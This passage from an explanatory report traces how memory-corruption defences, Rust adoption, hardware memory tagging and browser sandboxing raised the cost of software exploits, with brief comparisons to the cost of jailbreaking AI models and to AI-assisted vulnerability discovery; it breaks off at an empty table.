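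Moving everything to new positions after each wrong guess only doubles the attacker's average work. The attacker can no longer rule out positions already tried, so every guess succeeds with probability 1/*N* and the average number of guesses rises to *N*. Adding a single random bit also doubles the work, and a designer with room for more bits can double it again with each one.

If a layout has *n* random bits and stays the same between guesses, the average time to guess it is 2^(*n* − 1) times the time per guess. The table applies this formula to the experiment's rate and to a much slower rate of nine guesses a minute.

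| Random bits | Average number of guesses | Time at 152 guesses a second | Time at 9 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes | 2.5 days |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes | 40 days |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days | 28 years |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years | 116,000 years |

A 32-bit system could randomise at most 20 bits of an address without major changes to how it manages memory. Shacham and colleagues judged that 28 bits would make the attack infeasible, because it would take about ten days and crash the server's processes 152 times a second throughout, which an administrator would probably notice. The 64-bit processors then coming into use had room to randomise at least 40 bits.

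The experimental rate is only a rough guide. The ten runs took between 29 and 810 seconds, though trying all 65,536 positions at the average rate would take 431 seconds, so the rate must have varied a good deal. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because both machines were on a fast local network and Apache ran up to 150 child processes at once. But an attack on 16 bits would take only 36 minutes even if it were ten times slower.

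PaX's developers recommended running a program that detects crashes and reacts to them. Shacham and colleagues objected that if the program reacts to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker will make nine guesses a minute and go unnoticed. The attack still succeeds at that rate, but it takes about a thousand times as long, roughly the delay that ten more random bits in the memory addresses would add. Moving everything in memory to new random addresses after each guess adds only as much delay as one more bit.

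Their other objections to monitors are stronger. A monitor that shuts the server down after a crash lets anyone who can cause a crash take the site offline, and reports from 2000 estimated that Amazon lost about $180,000 per hour of downtime. Blocking the source of the crashes doesn't help against someone who controls hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers, because each one needs to connect only once. Even experts have trouble telling a harmless crash from an attack. In 2002 Apache's developers announced that a newly discovered flaw could only crash processes on 32-bit Unix systems, and had to correct themselves within days, after someone released a working exploit.

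The value of a defence that relies on chance is therefore the number of tries it forces on an attacker multiplied by the cost of each failed try. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. FAR.AI's figure of $58 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is in effect the cost of one try multiplied by the average number of tries. A company that bans accounts after suspicious requests raises the cost of each failure, but like the crash monitor, it will ban some harmless users, and a patient attacker can spread the tries over many accounts.

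### Finding the address instead of guessing it

Moving to 64-bit processors, as Shacham and colleagues recommended, mostly stopped attackers from guessing a library's randomised address, but did nothing against attackers who could read it. Randomisation usually moves a library as a single block, so one leaked address from inside the library reveals the position of everything else in it.

Szekeres and colleagues argue that an attacker can turn any memory-corruption error into a leak, for instance by changing the recorded length of a piece of text so that the program prints the memory beyond it. Getting the leaked address back from a distant server used to be difficult. It is easy in browsers, PDF viewers and office programs, because they run scripts from the web page or document they open. An attacker's script can read the address and assemble the rest of the exploit on the victim's machine.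 Five of the six exploits on their list used scripts this way, and all six got past both non-executable memory and address randomisation.

Extra random bits don't help once an address leaks, because the attacker no longer has to guess. Frequent reshuffling adds little protection against guessing, but it helps against leaks because a leaked address soon goes out of date. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) describes two products from its Lincoln Laboratory that move code around in memory each time a program accesses it. Hamed Okhravi, a security researcher there, calls them quick wins but only a partial solution for old systems.

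### Checking where a program goes

Most of these attacks make a program jump to a place its author never intended. In 2005 Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed a method of checking for such jumps, called control-flow integrity. Their tool works out in advance where each jump may go, and adds a check wherever the program reads a destination from memory. The method doesn't depend on a secret, so an attacker gains nothing by guessing or leaking one.

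Control-flow integrity depends on an accurate list of destinations. If a program calls a function from fifty places, the list allows the function to return to any of them, although only one is correct at any given moment. The first implementation was even looser for calls through a stored address, allowing each one to reach any function that the program calls this way. Keeping a separate copy of the return addresses solves the problem for returns but slows the program further.

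Even a perfect list would miss some attacks. For example, an overlong name can overwrite the data that marks a user as a visitor and make them an administrator, without changing any address. The program then follows a path that its source code allows for administrators, so the check finds nothing wrong. Researchers had shown by 2005 that such attacks were a realistic threat. In 2015 Carlini, who later turned to machine learning, showed with several colleagues that attackers could often do serious damage while staying on the paths that even a very precise list allows.

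### Why stronger defences went unused

Engineers knew how to stop all of these attacks. A program can record which memory each pointer may reach and whether that memory is still in use, and check the record at every access. Researchers built tools that add these checks to existing C programs and proved mathematically that the checks catch every memory error. The survey by Szekeres and colleagues compares these tools with the defences that vendors adopted instead.

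| Defence | Average slowdown | In general use by 2013 | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | Yes | Reuse of existing code |
| Canaries | 0% | Yes | Writes that miss the canary |
| Address randomisation of libraries | 0% | Yes | Leaked addresses |
| Restricting what each pointer may overwrite | 10% | No | Misuse of memory the program had already released |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | No | Jumps that the loose list allows |
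| Full memory safety, added to C | 116% | No | None |

Szekeres and colleagues took the slowdowns from the developers of each tool, who measured them on different machines and programs, so small differences between rows mean little. Even so, it is clear that vendors adopted defences that barely slowed programs, none of which gave complete protection. Full memory safety more than doubled the average running time, and quadrupled it in the worst case.

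Szekeres and colleagues estimate that defences which slow a program by more than about 10 per cent rarely come into wide use. Some in the industry put the limit at 5 per cent, as Microsoft did in the rules of a prize contest for new defences. On 32-bit machines, most versions of Linux randomised the position of libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, even though one fixed part is enough for an attacker, because making the program movable slowed it by about 10 per cent.

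Compatibility was an equally serious obstacle, and led vendors to pass over even defences near the 10 per cent limit. Programs rely on other companies' libraries, which the programs' developers often can't recompile. When a protected program shares memory with an unprotected library, the protection's records go out of date and the program may halt when nobody is attacking it, which few companies will accept in a product. Some defences also required programmers to annotate their source code by hand, which most experts in industry considered impractical, and others had to analyse a program and all its libraries together. Control-flow integrity worked well for operating-system kernels, whose parts developers link into a single unit, but poorly for ordinary applications that load shared libraries.

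Full memory safety was an effective defence, but its overhead was more than vendors and their customers would accept. Williams-King and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nobody has ever created an effective defence that withstands further scrutiny by attackers. The long run of successful attacks is better evidence that a defence must have low overhead and rarely interfere with legitimate use than that defence was impossible. AI companies face similar pressure. Anthropic's classifiers of early 2025 added 24 per cent to compute, far more overhead than software vendors accepted.

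### What the mitigations achieved

Memory errors stayed common because mitigations leave the flaws in place. Williams-King and colleagues, citing Microsoft (2019) among others, estimated that memory errors make up about 70 per cent of all vulnerabilities reported each year, and MIT gave the same estimate for software in 2025. Google's Chromium project, which develops the code behind Chrome, reported a similar share of its serious security bugs in 2020. Microsoft and Chromium were counting flaws in their own products, which are largely written in C and C++, so their figures do not describe all software. Web applications, for example, are prone to other flaws, such as SQL injection.

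The 70 per cent figure is also a poor measure of the mitigations, because they could change only how much an attacker gained from an error.

By that measure the mitigations achieved a lot. In 1988 one overlong line of input was enough to take over a machine. By 2012 an exploit for an up-to-date browser had to corrupt memory, use the corruption to read an address, and build a matching chain of code fragments before it could take control. CSET notes that attackers often have to combine several vulnerabilities to get past the mitigations. They also have to repeat much of the work for each target, because the available fragments and their positions differ between versions of a program.

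Many flaws that would once have given an attacker control now only crash the program. Cowan and colleagues expected this benefit from StackGuard. They argued that if an attack can only interrupt a service, the developer can fix the flaw in the next release without rushing out a patch, and administrators no longer have to install urgent fixes several times a month.

It is harder to show that exploits became rarer overall. Reports of new memory errors fell after 2007, but the number of exploits did not, at least up to 2012. Published counts also leave out exploits that their owners keep secret. The change in who could write an exploit is clearer. In the late 1990s a patient reader of *Phrack* could build a working one. All six exploits that Szekeres and colleagues list came from VUPEN, a French company whose business was selling them.

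## What did memory-safe languages change, and why so late?

Canaries, address randomisation and other mitigations left memory errors in the code but made them harder to exploit. Removing the errors meant checking every use of memory, and tools that added these checks to C programs made the programs take more than twice as long to run. Rust gives nearly the same protection with a small fraction of that slowdown, because its compiler does most of the checking before the program runs.

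### How Rust's rules work

The most common memory error besides buffer overflows is the use-after-free, in which a program releases a block of memory and later uses it through an old pointer. By then the block may hold something else, perhaps data that an attacker supplied. In C, programmers must release each block exactly once and never use it afterwards, which is hard in a program with thousands of pointers.

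Rust prevents this with a few rules about how a program may use data. Each piece of data has one owner, which is a variable, and the program releases the memory when that variable goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through references, which may not outlast the owner. At any moment, the data can have any number of references that only read it or a single reference that can change it, but not both.

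Here is a short program that breaks the rules:

```rust
let mut names = vec!["Ada", "Grace"];
let first = &names[0];
names.push("Barbara");
println!("{}", first);
```

The program makes a list of two names, borrows a reference called `first` to the first name, adds a third name, and then prints the first name through the reference. A list occupies adjacent cells of memory, so if there is no room for another name, the program has to copy the whole list somewhere else and release the old cells, and `first` would still point to the old cells. The same program in C++ compiles and may work for years before it goes wrong. Rust's compiler rejects it because the third line changes the list while `first` is still in use. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the program compiles.

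The compiler can't catch every overflow this way, because the position a program looks up in a list may depend on what a user types. Rust therefore stores the length of each list and checks it while the program runs, halting the program if the position is out of range. This check adds little running time. Tools that add full memory safety to C are slow because C source code doesn't record which part of the program owns each piece of memory, so the tools have to track every pointer while the program runs. Rust programmers supply most of that information when they write the code, but the compiler also rejects some programs that would have been safe.

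### What "unsafe" blocks leave open

Some necessary code cannot follow the rules. A program that controls a device may have to write to a particular memory address, and Rust's compiler can't check a C library that a Rust program calls. Rust allows such code inside a block marked "unsafe", where the programmer may use raw pointers and call C functions but is responsible for using them correctly. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside the block. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's account of its use of the language.

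Safe Rust code is therefore memory-safe only if the unsafe code it relies on is correct. Reviewers still benefit greatly, because they can concentrate on a few marked places, but they miss things. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes flaws that a new Anthropic model found in widely used software. One was in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of program that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart when they share a computer. Its developers had used a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in an unsafe operation and let a hostile customer write to memory outside their own share. The model did not manage to turn it into a working exploit.

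Seven months later, Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory errors that its AI scanning system had found in Rust's standard library. Bae (2026) explains in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that some could affect a programmer who had written only safe code, because the library's own unsafe code relied on assumptions that were not always true, such as that a function supplied by the user would behave correctly. Bae still considers Rust's safety model worth keeping, but the findings show that Rust falls short of worst-case security, even for memory errors alone.

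### Why it took so long

Memory-safe languages are older than C. Lisp dates from 1958 and manages memory with a garbage collector, a routine that finds data the program can no longer reach and releases it. Java, released in 1995, does the same. The US Department of Defense commissioned Ada for military systems, and it became a standard in 1983. Ada checks positions in lists as Rust does, but it lets programmers release memory by hand without a check.

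A garbage collector needs extra memory and may interrupt the program at awkward moments. A company's payroll system can tolerate this, but a phone's modem has to respond to the network on time. Jacobs's *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* lists these delays as one reason modem makers stayed with C and C++. Much the same was true of operating-system kernels and browsers. Android's developers had Java from the start, and later Kotlin, another memory-safe language, but Vander Stoep treats these languages as a complement to C and C++, not a replacement.

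Rust was the first widely used language to offer memory safety at roughly the speed of C without a garbage collector. It began nearly 20 years ago at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox (Consumer Reports, *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*). Its first stable release came in 2015, and Android has supported it since 2021.

Companies also had decades of C and C++ code that they could not practically discard. Google's approach was to make Rust work smoothly alongside it. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes this as a practical alternative to rewriting, and reports that Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million and developed tools for connecting Rust to C++. The first step can be small, as it was in the Pixel 10 phone's modem. Its firmware contains tens of megabytes of mostly C and C++ code, in which Google's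 own researchers had found more than two dozen vulnerabilities. Google replaced only the part that reads replies from the internet's address directory, because anyone on the network might send it a malicious reply. Jacobs says the Rust addition is 371 kilobytes.

Governments began promoting memory-safe languages fairly late. The US National Security Agency issued an advisory in 2022 urging organisations to use them where possible, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. In June 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Android's developers had already prioritised memory-safe languages around 2019, which Google attributes to the growing cost and complexity of dealing with memory errors. In this case, government pressure followed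 the change.

### Android's record

Google's own figures put memory errors at 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. A share can fall because other kinds of flaw increase, so the counts matter too. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory vulnerabilities for 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024, a fall of 84 per cent.

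Together, the shares and counts imply that Android had roughly 70 vulnerabilities other than memory errors in 2019 and roughly 114 in 2024. The increase may only mean that people looked harder for other flaws once memory errors became scarce, but Rust did not eliminate those flaws. Google argues that overall risk still fell, because memory errors tend to be more severe and attackers are more likely to exploit them.

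Google's Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, against about 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in roughly 5 million lines. It was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a program that reads image files, and Google's developers fixed it before public release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out blocks of memory, would have made the flaw impossible to exploit anyway, because it leaves inaccessible zones around large blocks.

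A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, but the gap is so large that chance hardly matters. If the true density were about 1 per million lines, still far below that of C and C++, 5 million lines would contain five or six flaws on average, and finding only one would be unusual. The difference in the code's age is a more serious problem. Security researchers have searched Android's C and C++ for many years, while most of its Rust is recent, so some flaws in the Rust probably remain undiscovered. Even if Google had found only one in ten, the density would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than for C and C++.

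The unsafe blocks also seem to contain fewer memory errors than one might expect. They make up 4 per cent of the 5 million lines, or 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 memory errors if they were as prone to them as C. Vander Stoep doesn't claim to know why there are so few, but he suggests that programmers check unsafe blocks more carefully and keep them small enough to understand. More flaws may turn up as AI scanners improve, as happened with Rust's standard library.

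Rust also seems to save developers time. Google compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, made by overlapping groups of its developers. It had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. The comparison rules out some other explanations, but Google didn't assign the work at random, and writing a new component in Rust may be easier than altering an old one in C++. The figures are better evidence that Rust didn't slow the developers down than that it made them four times more reliable.

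### Why changing only new code pays off

By 2024, memory errors had fallen to a quarter of all vulnerabilities in Android, even though most of its code was still C and C++. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that people gradually find and fix the flaws in older code.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long flaws lasted. They estimated the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it for more than 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox. The lifetimes were close to an exponential distribution. If the mean lifetime is *λ*, the probability density of a lifetime *x* is

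*f*(*x*) = (1/*λ*) e^(−*x*/*λ*)

and the share of flaws that survive to age *t* is e^(−*t*/*λ*). In other words, people find the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year, however old the code is. The mean across all the projects was 1,501 days, which implies that half the flaws are gone after 1,041 days.

Google used this to compare new code with five-year-old code. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, e^(1,826/1,501) is about 3.4, so new code should have about 3.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as the older code. Android and Chromium find flaws sooner, and their mean lifetime of 2.5 years gives e^(5/2.5), or about 7.4. The study's averages for individual projects give a wider range.

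| Code | Mean lifetime of a flaw | Time for half the flaws to go | Reduction in flaws per line after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 11 times |
| Google's assumption for Android and Chromium | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 7.4 times |
| All 11 projects | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 3.4 times |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.9 times |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 4.9 years | 2 times |

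Writing a new component in Rust therefore prevents far more flaws per line than rewriting a five-year-old component removes. Google ran a simulation that assumed a codebase doubling every six years, a mean vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, and a ten-year switch to memory-safe languages for new code. The simulated number of memory vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

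Android's counts fit this model reasonably well. If the team had stopped writing unsafe code altogether in 2019, then with a mean vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, the count would have fallen from 223 that year to about 45 in 2023 and 30 in 2024. The actual count was about 70 in 2023, and the projection for 2024 was 36. Both are somewhat higher than the model's figures, as expected, since the team kept adding some C++. The counts vary too much from year to year for a stricter test, and Google also attributes part of the decline to its work on making the old code safer.

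Older code gets safer because people repair it, and there is little sign that programmers learned to write better C. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that both projects had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws people fixed rose by about 43 days a year. They thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that developers were working through a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones.

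Better tools for finding bugs did not solve the problem either. From about 2016, many open-source projects adopted improved fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers to uncover a burst of old memory errors in Linux and then reduce how long such errors survived, but they saw no noticeable effect.

### What AI has done to the argument about old code

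The lifetimes in these studies come only from flaws that somebody found, so flaws that no existing method could detect are missing from the data. A better method could uncover many of them at once, and this may now be happening. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the flaw in the virtual machine monitor, also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video-processing program. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

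These examples are less alarming than their ages suggest. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily build an exploit from the FFmpeg flaw. They also observed that people had already found almost all the simple flaws in such software, as the decay model predicts. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reports that the same AI model found one confirmed low-severity vulnerability and about twenty other bugs in curl, a long-established C program for transferring data.

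Other old flaws are dangerous. Android's security update for November 2026 fixed 216 flaws, and the most severe was a buffer overflow that could let an attacker run code on a phone without its user doing anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the flaw was in a C++ file with a copyright date of 2017, though nobody has established when the error entered the file. It also reports that 43.6 per cent of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes. Flaws on those phones don't decay, because the model assumes that somebody installs the fixes.

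As old flaws become easier to find, replacing old code becomes more worthwhile, and AI may reduce the effort required. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google used AI to translate giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, into Rust without making it slower. Google's engineers checked the translation by differential fuzzing, giving both versions the same inputs and comparing the results. People still had to supervise the work, and success with one small library is weak evidence about the effort of replacing an operating system. Google's 2024 argument for starting with new code still holds, but its argument against rewriting old code is now weaker.

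### Checking memory in hardware

Chip makers tried another way to protect the old code. In 2019 Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published a specification for memory tagging. The system gives each block of memory one of 16 tags and stores the same tag in the pointer to that block. When the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags, and a mismatch can stop the program. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so an overflow into the next block causes a mismatch. The system also changes a block's tag when the memory is reused, which catches most attempts to use an old pointer.

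Apple judged Arm's original design too weak to stop a deliberate attacker. *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes Apple's work with Arm on an improved version, published in 2022, and the system Apple built on it for the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. Arm's original design allowed the processor to report a mismatch late, which gave an attacker a moment to act. Apple's processor checks every tag before it allows access. It is also designed to keep tags secret, because an attacker who learns a tag can forge a matching pointer, just as a leaked address defeats address randomisation. Researchers had shown that attackers could learn the tags on Google's Pixel phones by measuring tiny differences in the processor's timing.

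Tagging uses memory and processor time. Apple reduced this overhead by tagging only the smaller blocks, which its memory allocators couldn't protect on their own, and by designing the chip around the expected number of checks. The protection is always on for the operating system's kernel and more than 70 other processes. Google leaves tagging off on Android unless the user turns it on.

Apple's attack team spent five years trying to break the system. It tried to adapt earlier real attacks on iPhones to the new protection, but could not get any of them to work, even after swapping in different flaws. No outsider has published a comparable test that supports Apple's claim. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) points out that GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system for Pixel phones, already had similar protection, and that Apple's version doesn't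 stop everything. For example, it misses an overflow that stays inside a single block, because the whole block has the same tag.

Memory tagging is only a mitigation. It can protect existing C and C++ code without a rewrite, but only on phones with the new chips, so it complements the move to safe languages.

### What made the change work

Memory safety has an exact definition that doesn't depend on any particular attack, and a compiler can check it without knowing what the program is for or what its user intends. Safeguards on AI models often have to judge purpose and intent. The definition of memory safety is also narrow, so a program written entirely in safe Rust can still send private data to the wrong person.

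Rust builds the definition into the language. Outside unsafe blocks, the compiler rejects code that breaks the ownership rules, so nobody has to foresee how an attacker might exploit the mistake, as the designers of canaries had to. Google says the same approach had already worked against cross-site scripting, in which text an attacker submits to a website runs as code in other visitors' browsers. The fix for SQL injection is similar.

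Full memory safety for C had an exact definition and reliable enforcement by 2013, but vendors rejected it because it made programs too slow. Rust made new code memory-safe with little loss of speed. Developers could adopt it one component at a time without replacing the rest of their code, and sometimes the new component ran faster. Chromium used to run its QR code generator in a separate, restricted process in case it contained a memory error. After developers rewrote the generator in Rust, they could drop that precaution, and it ran 20 times faster.

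## How did browsers and phones become costly to attack?

Most of Chrome is still C++, and running that code in restricted processes remains one of the main protections. Since 2008 browser makers have assumed that attackers will keep finding flaws, and have tried to make each flaw less useful to them.

### When visiting a page was enough

In the late 2000s a web page could infect a computer with malware without the user clicking on anything. The page contained an exploit for the browser, or for a plug-in that let the browser play video or open PDF files, and the exploit installed the malware. Security researchers call this a drive-by download. Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues processed billions of web addresses over ten months for *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (2008) and found more than 3 million that infected visitors this way. About 1.3 per cent of Google searches returned at least one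 of them. The addresses belonged to more than 180,000 websites, according to Google's blog post about the work, *All Your iFrame Are Point to Us* (Provos, 2008).

Criminals could buy or rent exploits instead of writing their own. An exploit kit was a package of exploits for several browsers and plug-ins, which examined each visitor's software and chose an exploit to match. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) traces these kits back to at least 2006. Most makers charged a flat fee. The Phoenix kit cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole was the most popular kit, and its developer rented out ready-made servers for between $50 an hour and $500 a month and kept the exploits up to date.

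These prices allow a rough estimate of what an infected computer cost. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed it infecting 9 to 14 per cent of visitors. One service paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visitors they sent. A criminal who rented Blackhole for a month and bought 100,000 visits at those rates would have spent $580 to $800 and infected 9,000 to 14,000 computers, which works out at 4 to 9 cents each. The infection rates are anecdotal, but even if they were ten times too high, each computer would have cost less than a dollar.

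### A sandbox for the part that reads web pages

Most browsers in 2008 ran as a single program with all the user's privileges, so an attacker who took over any part could read the user's files and install software. In Chrome, which Google released that September, a rendering engine reads web pages and runs their scripts, while a separate browser kernel handles files, the network and the screen. The rendering engine runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can reach almost anything outside itself only through the kernel. The Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) describes the aim as containing an attacker who can already run code in the browser.

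The designers put the riskiest work inside the sandbox. For example, the kernel downloads a website's icon but doesn't try to read the image. It passes the file to the rendering engine, which returns plain pixels. An attacker who hides an exploit in the icon therefore takes over only the rendering engine.

Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, took 129 flaws disclosed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari over the previous year and worked out where each would have fallen in Chrome. They assumed an attacker who had a working exploit and could get people to visit a website. This was realistic, since a web address with a certificate cost about $5 and an earlier study had attracted 250,000 visitors for about $50. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run code, the sandbox would have contained 38, or 70 per cent. Another 11 would have been in the browser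 kernel. Eight of those came from passing unchecked requests to the operating system, which more sandboxing would not have stopped.

To install malware through the rendering engine, an attacker now needed a second flaw that led out of the sandbox. But the design left two large gaps to stay compatible with existing websites. Plug-ins ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because some had to write files or use the webcam. And one rendering engine could act for any website, so an attacker who took it over could steal the user's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in, for every site.

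### Faster updates and fewer plug-ins

A vendor's fix protects only the people who install it. In mid-2008 about 45 per cent of people who visited Google were not using the latest version of their browser. Chrome checked for updates every five hours and installed them in the background, and the new version ran the next time the user opened the browser. At first users couldn't turn this off.

Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, used Google's server logs to compare browsers' update methods. Three weeks after a release, at best 97 per cent of Chrome users were on the new version, compared with 85 per cent for Firefox, which asked for one click. The best results were 53 per cent for Safari and 24 per cent for Opera, which required about ten decisions from users. An exploit for a flaw fixed three weeks earlier could therefore still work on 3 per cent of Chrome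 users and 76 per cent of Opera users. The comparison covers only updates within a major version, and they couldn't measure Internet Explorer because it didn't report its exact version.

Exploit kits depended on slow updates. The security company Trend Micro counted 13 flaws in Adobe's Flash Player among those that kits adopted in 2015. The Angler kit added four of them between 7 and 29 days after Adobe had released a fix. Its customers did not need a zero-day as long as enough people were a month late in installing updates.

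Exploit-kit activity fell by 94 per cent between January and May 2016, according to Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?*, and was still at about a tenth of its earlier level in early 2017. By May 2017 a fully updated computer had been safe from the commercial kits for a year. Police action played a part, but researchers disagree about how much. *The Decline of Exploit Kits*, a study from Imperial College London, credits arrests with ending the kits' growth. Proofpoint accepts that the arrests connected with Angler mattered, but gives more weight to quicker patching and the decline of plug-ins. Rivals normally take over when one criminal supplier disappears, it argues, and this time the rival kits grew only moderately.

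Removing plug-ins took longer than the collapse, so it can't be the whole explanation. Chrome dropped the old plug-in interface, and with it Java, in 2015, but Flash lasted until the end of 2020. Faster patching of Flash seems to have mattered earlier. Proofpoint's *Where have all exploit kits gone* cites an analysis by the security company Qualys, which found that users and companies patched Flash flaws about 40 per cent faster in 2016 than the year before. Once plug-ins were gone, an attacker had to find flaws in the browser itself, which was sandboxed and usually up to date.

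According to Proofpoint, criminals turned from attacking browsers to tricking people, mostly by email, which worked better. Proofpoint sells email security, so it has an interest in saying this, but the fall in browser attacks is hard to explain unless attackers had found a better method.

### More walls inside the browser

Site Isolation stopped a single compromised rendering engine from acting for every website. Chrome now gives each site its own rendering process, and the browser's main process gives it only that site's cookies and other data. Google had worked on the idea for years, but it became urgent in January 2018, when Spectre was disclosed. Spectre is a processor flaw that lets a web page's script read other data in the same process, even if the browser has no bugs. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) concluded in *Site Isolation* that it was no longer safe to keep pages from different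 sites in one process.

Google turned on Site Isolation, which runs each site in its own process, for all sites on desktop computers in 2018 and for sites that users log into on Android a year later, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. The extra processes use memory, and phones have less of it. On a desktop, an attacker who takes over one site's rendering process now needs a second flaw to read the user's email in another tab, whereas previously the first was enough.

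The newest barrier surrounds V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *The V8 Sandbox* (Programming Conference, 2025) reports that all the Chrome exploits caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began by corrupting memory in a rendering process, and that 60 per cent of them used a flaw in V8. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language would probably not fix this, because its typical flaw is a subtle mistake in translating a script into machine code, such as omitting a check wrongly judged unnecessary. Rust, for example, can check the memory use of the translator but not of the machine code it produces.

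V8's developers therefore confined the damage. The V8 sandbox keeps JavaScript's data in one large reserved region of memory and replaces the pointers inside it with distances from the region's start, so a corrupted distance still leads to a place inside the region. They stopped calling the sandbox experimental in 2024, after almost three years of work, but said they still had problems to solve before it was a strong barrier. A typical attack that starts in V8 now needs one flaw in V8, a second to escape the V8 sandbox and a third to escape Chrome's. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), the developers' slides for the OffensiveCon conference, states that nobody yet knew how hard escaping the V8 sandbox would be.

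### Zero-days did not run out

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days used by attackers. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, which is higher than before 2021. After nearly two decades of sandboxes and automatic updates, attackers can still find flaws that vendors don't know about.

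Attackers now find zero-days in different places. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days of 2025 (fewer than nine), a historical low. Nearly half were in products for businesses, and about half of those were in networking and security equipment. Some of these were old kinds of flaw, such as SQL injection, that attackers could exploit without corrupting memory. Charrier and colleagues found that every browser sandbox escape they examined from 2025 went through the operating system or the device's hardware, and none was a general attack on the sandbox. An exploit written for phones with one make of graphics chip, for instance, may therefore be useless on others.

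The count is a poor measure of security because it covers only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues suspect that recorded browser attacks fell partly because attackers got better at hiding them. Attacks on routers and similar devices probably go unrecorded more often, because these devices usually can't run the software that detects intruders. Google also revises old figures as cases come to light, and its total for 2024 has risen from 75 to 78, according to VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*.

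Better defences can also raise the zero-day count. If an attack on a phone used to need one flaw and now needs three, the same number of attacks uses three times as many zero-days. This partly explains why mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, when investigators found several chains of three or more flaws. One chain combined a flaw in Chrome's renderer with two in the graphics software of Qualcomm's chips.

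### What an exploit earns

Contests give some idea of how hard the work is. At Pwn2Own, held yearly since 2007, contestants try to break into fully updated products for prize money. In 2009 they broke Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari, for $5,000 a flaw, but nobody broke Chrome. Charlie Miller, who broke Safari, said he knew of a flaw in Chrome but couldn't exploit it because of the sandbox. In 2012 VUPEN became the first to break Chrome at the contest, using two flaws together. Its founder said the work had taken about six weeks.

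In 2024 one contestant, Manfred Paul, broke Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari and won $202,500. He earned $100,000 of that for Firefox, where he also escaped the sandbox. In Chrome and Edge, which share most of their code, he got only as far as the rendering engine, and one exploit for both earned him $42,500. The prize for Firefox had risen twentyfold in 15 years, though a contest can't show how long a browser would last against all attackers, because the organisers set the prizes and contestants choose their targets.

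Brokers and vendors also publish what they will pay. Zerodium, which VUPEN's founder started in 2015, and its competitor Crowdfense bought exploits for government customers, while Apple pays researchers to report flaws so that it can fix them.

| Date | Buyer | Highest offer | For |
|---|---|---|---|
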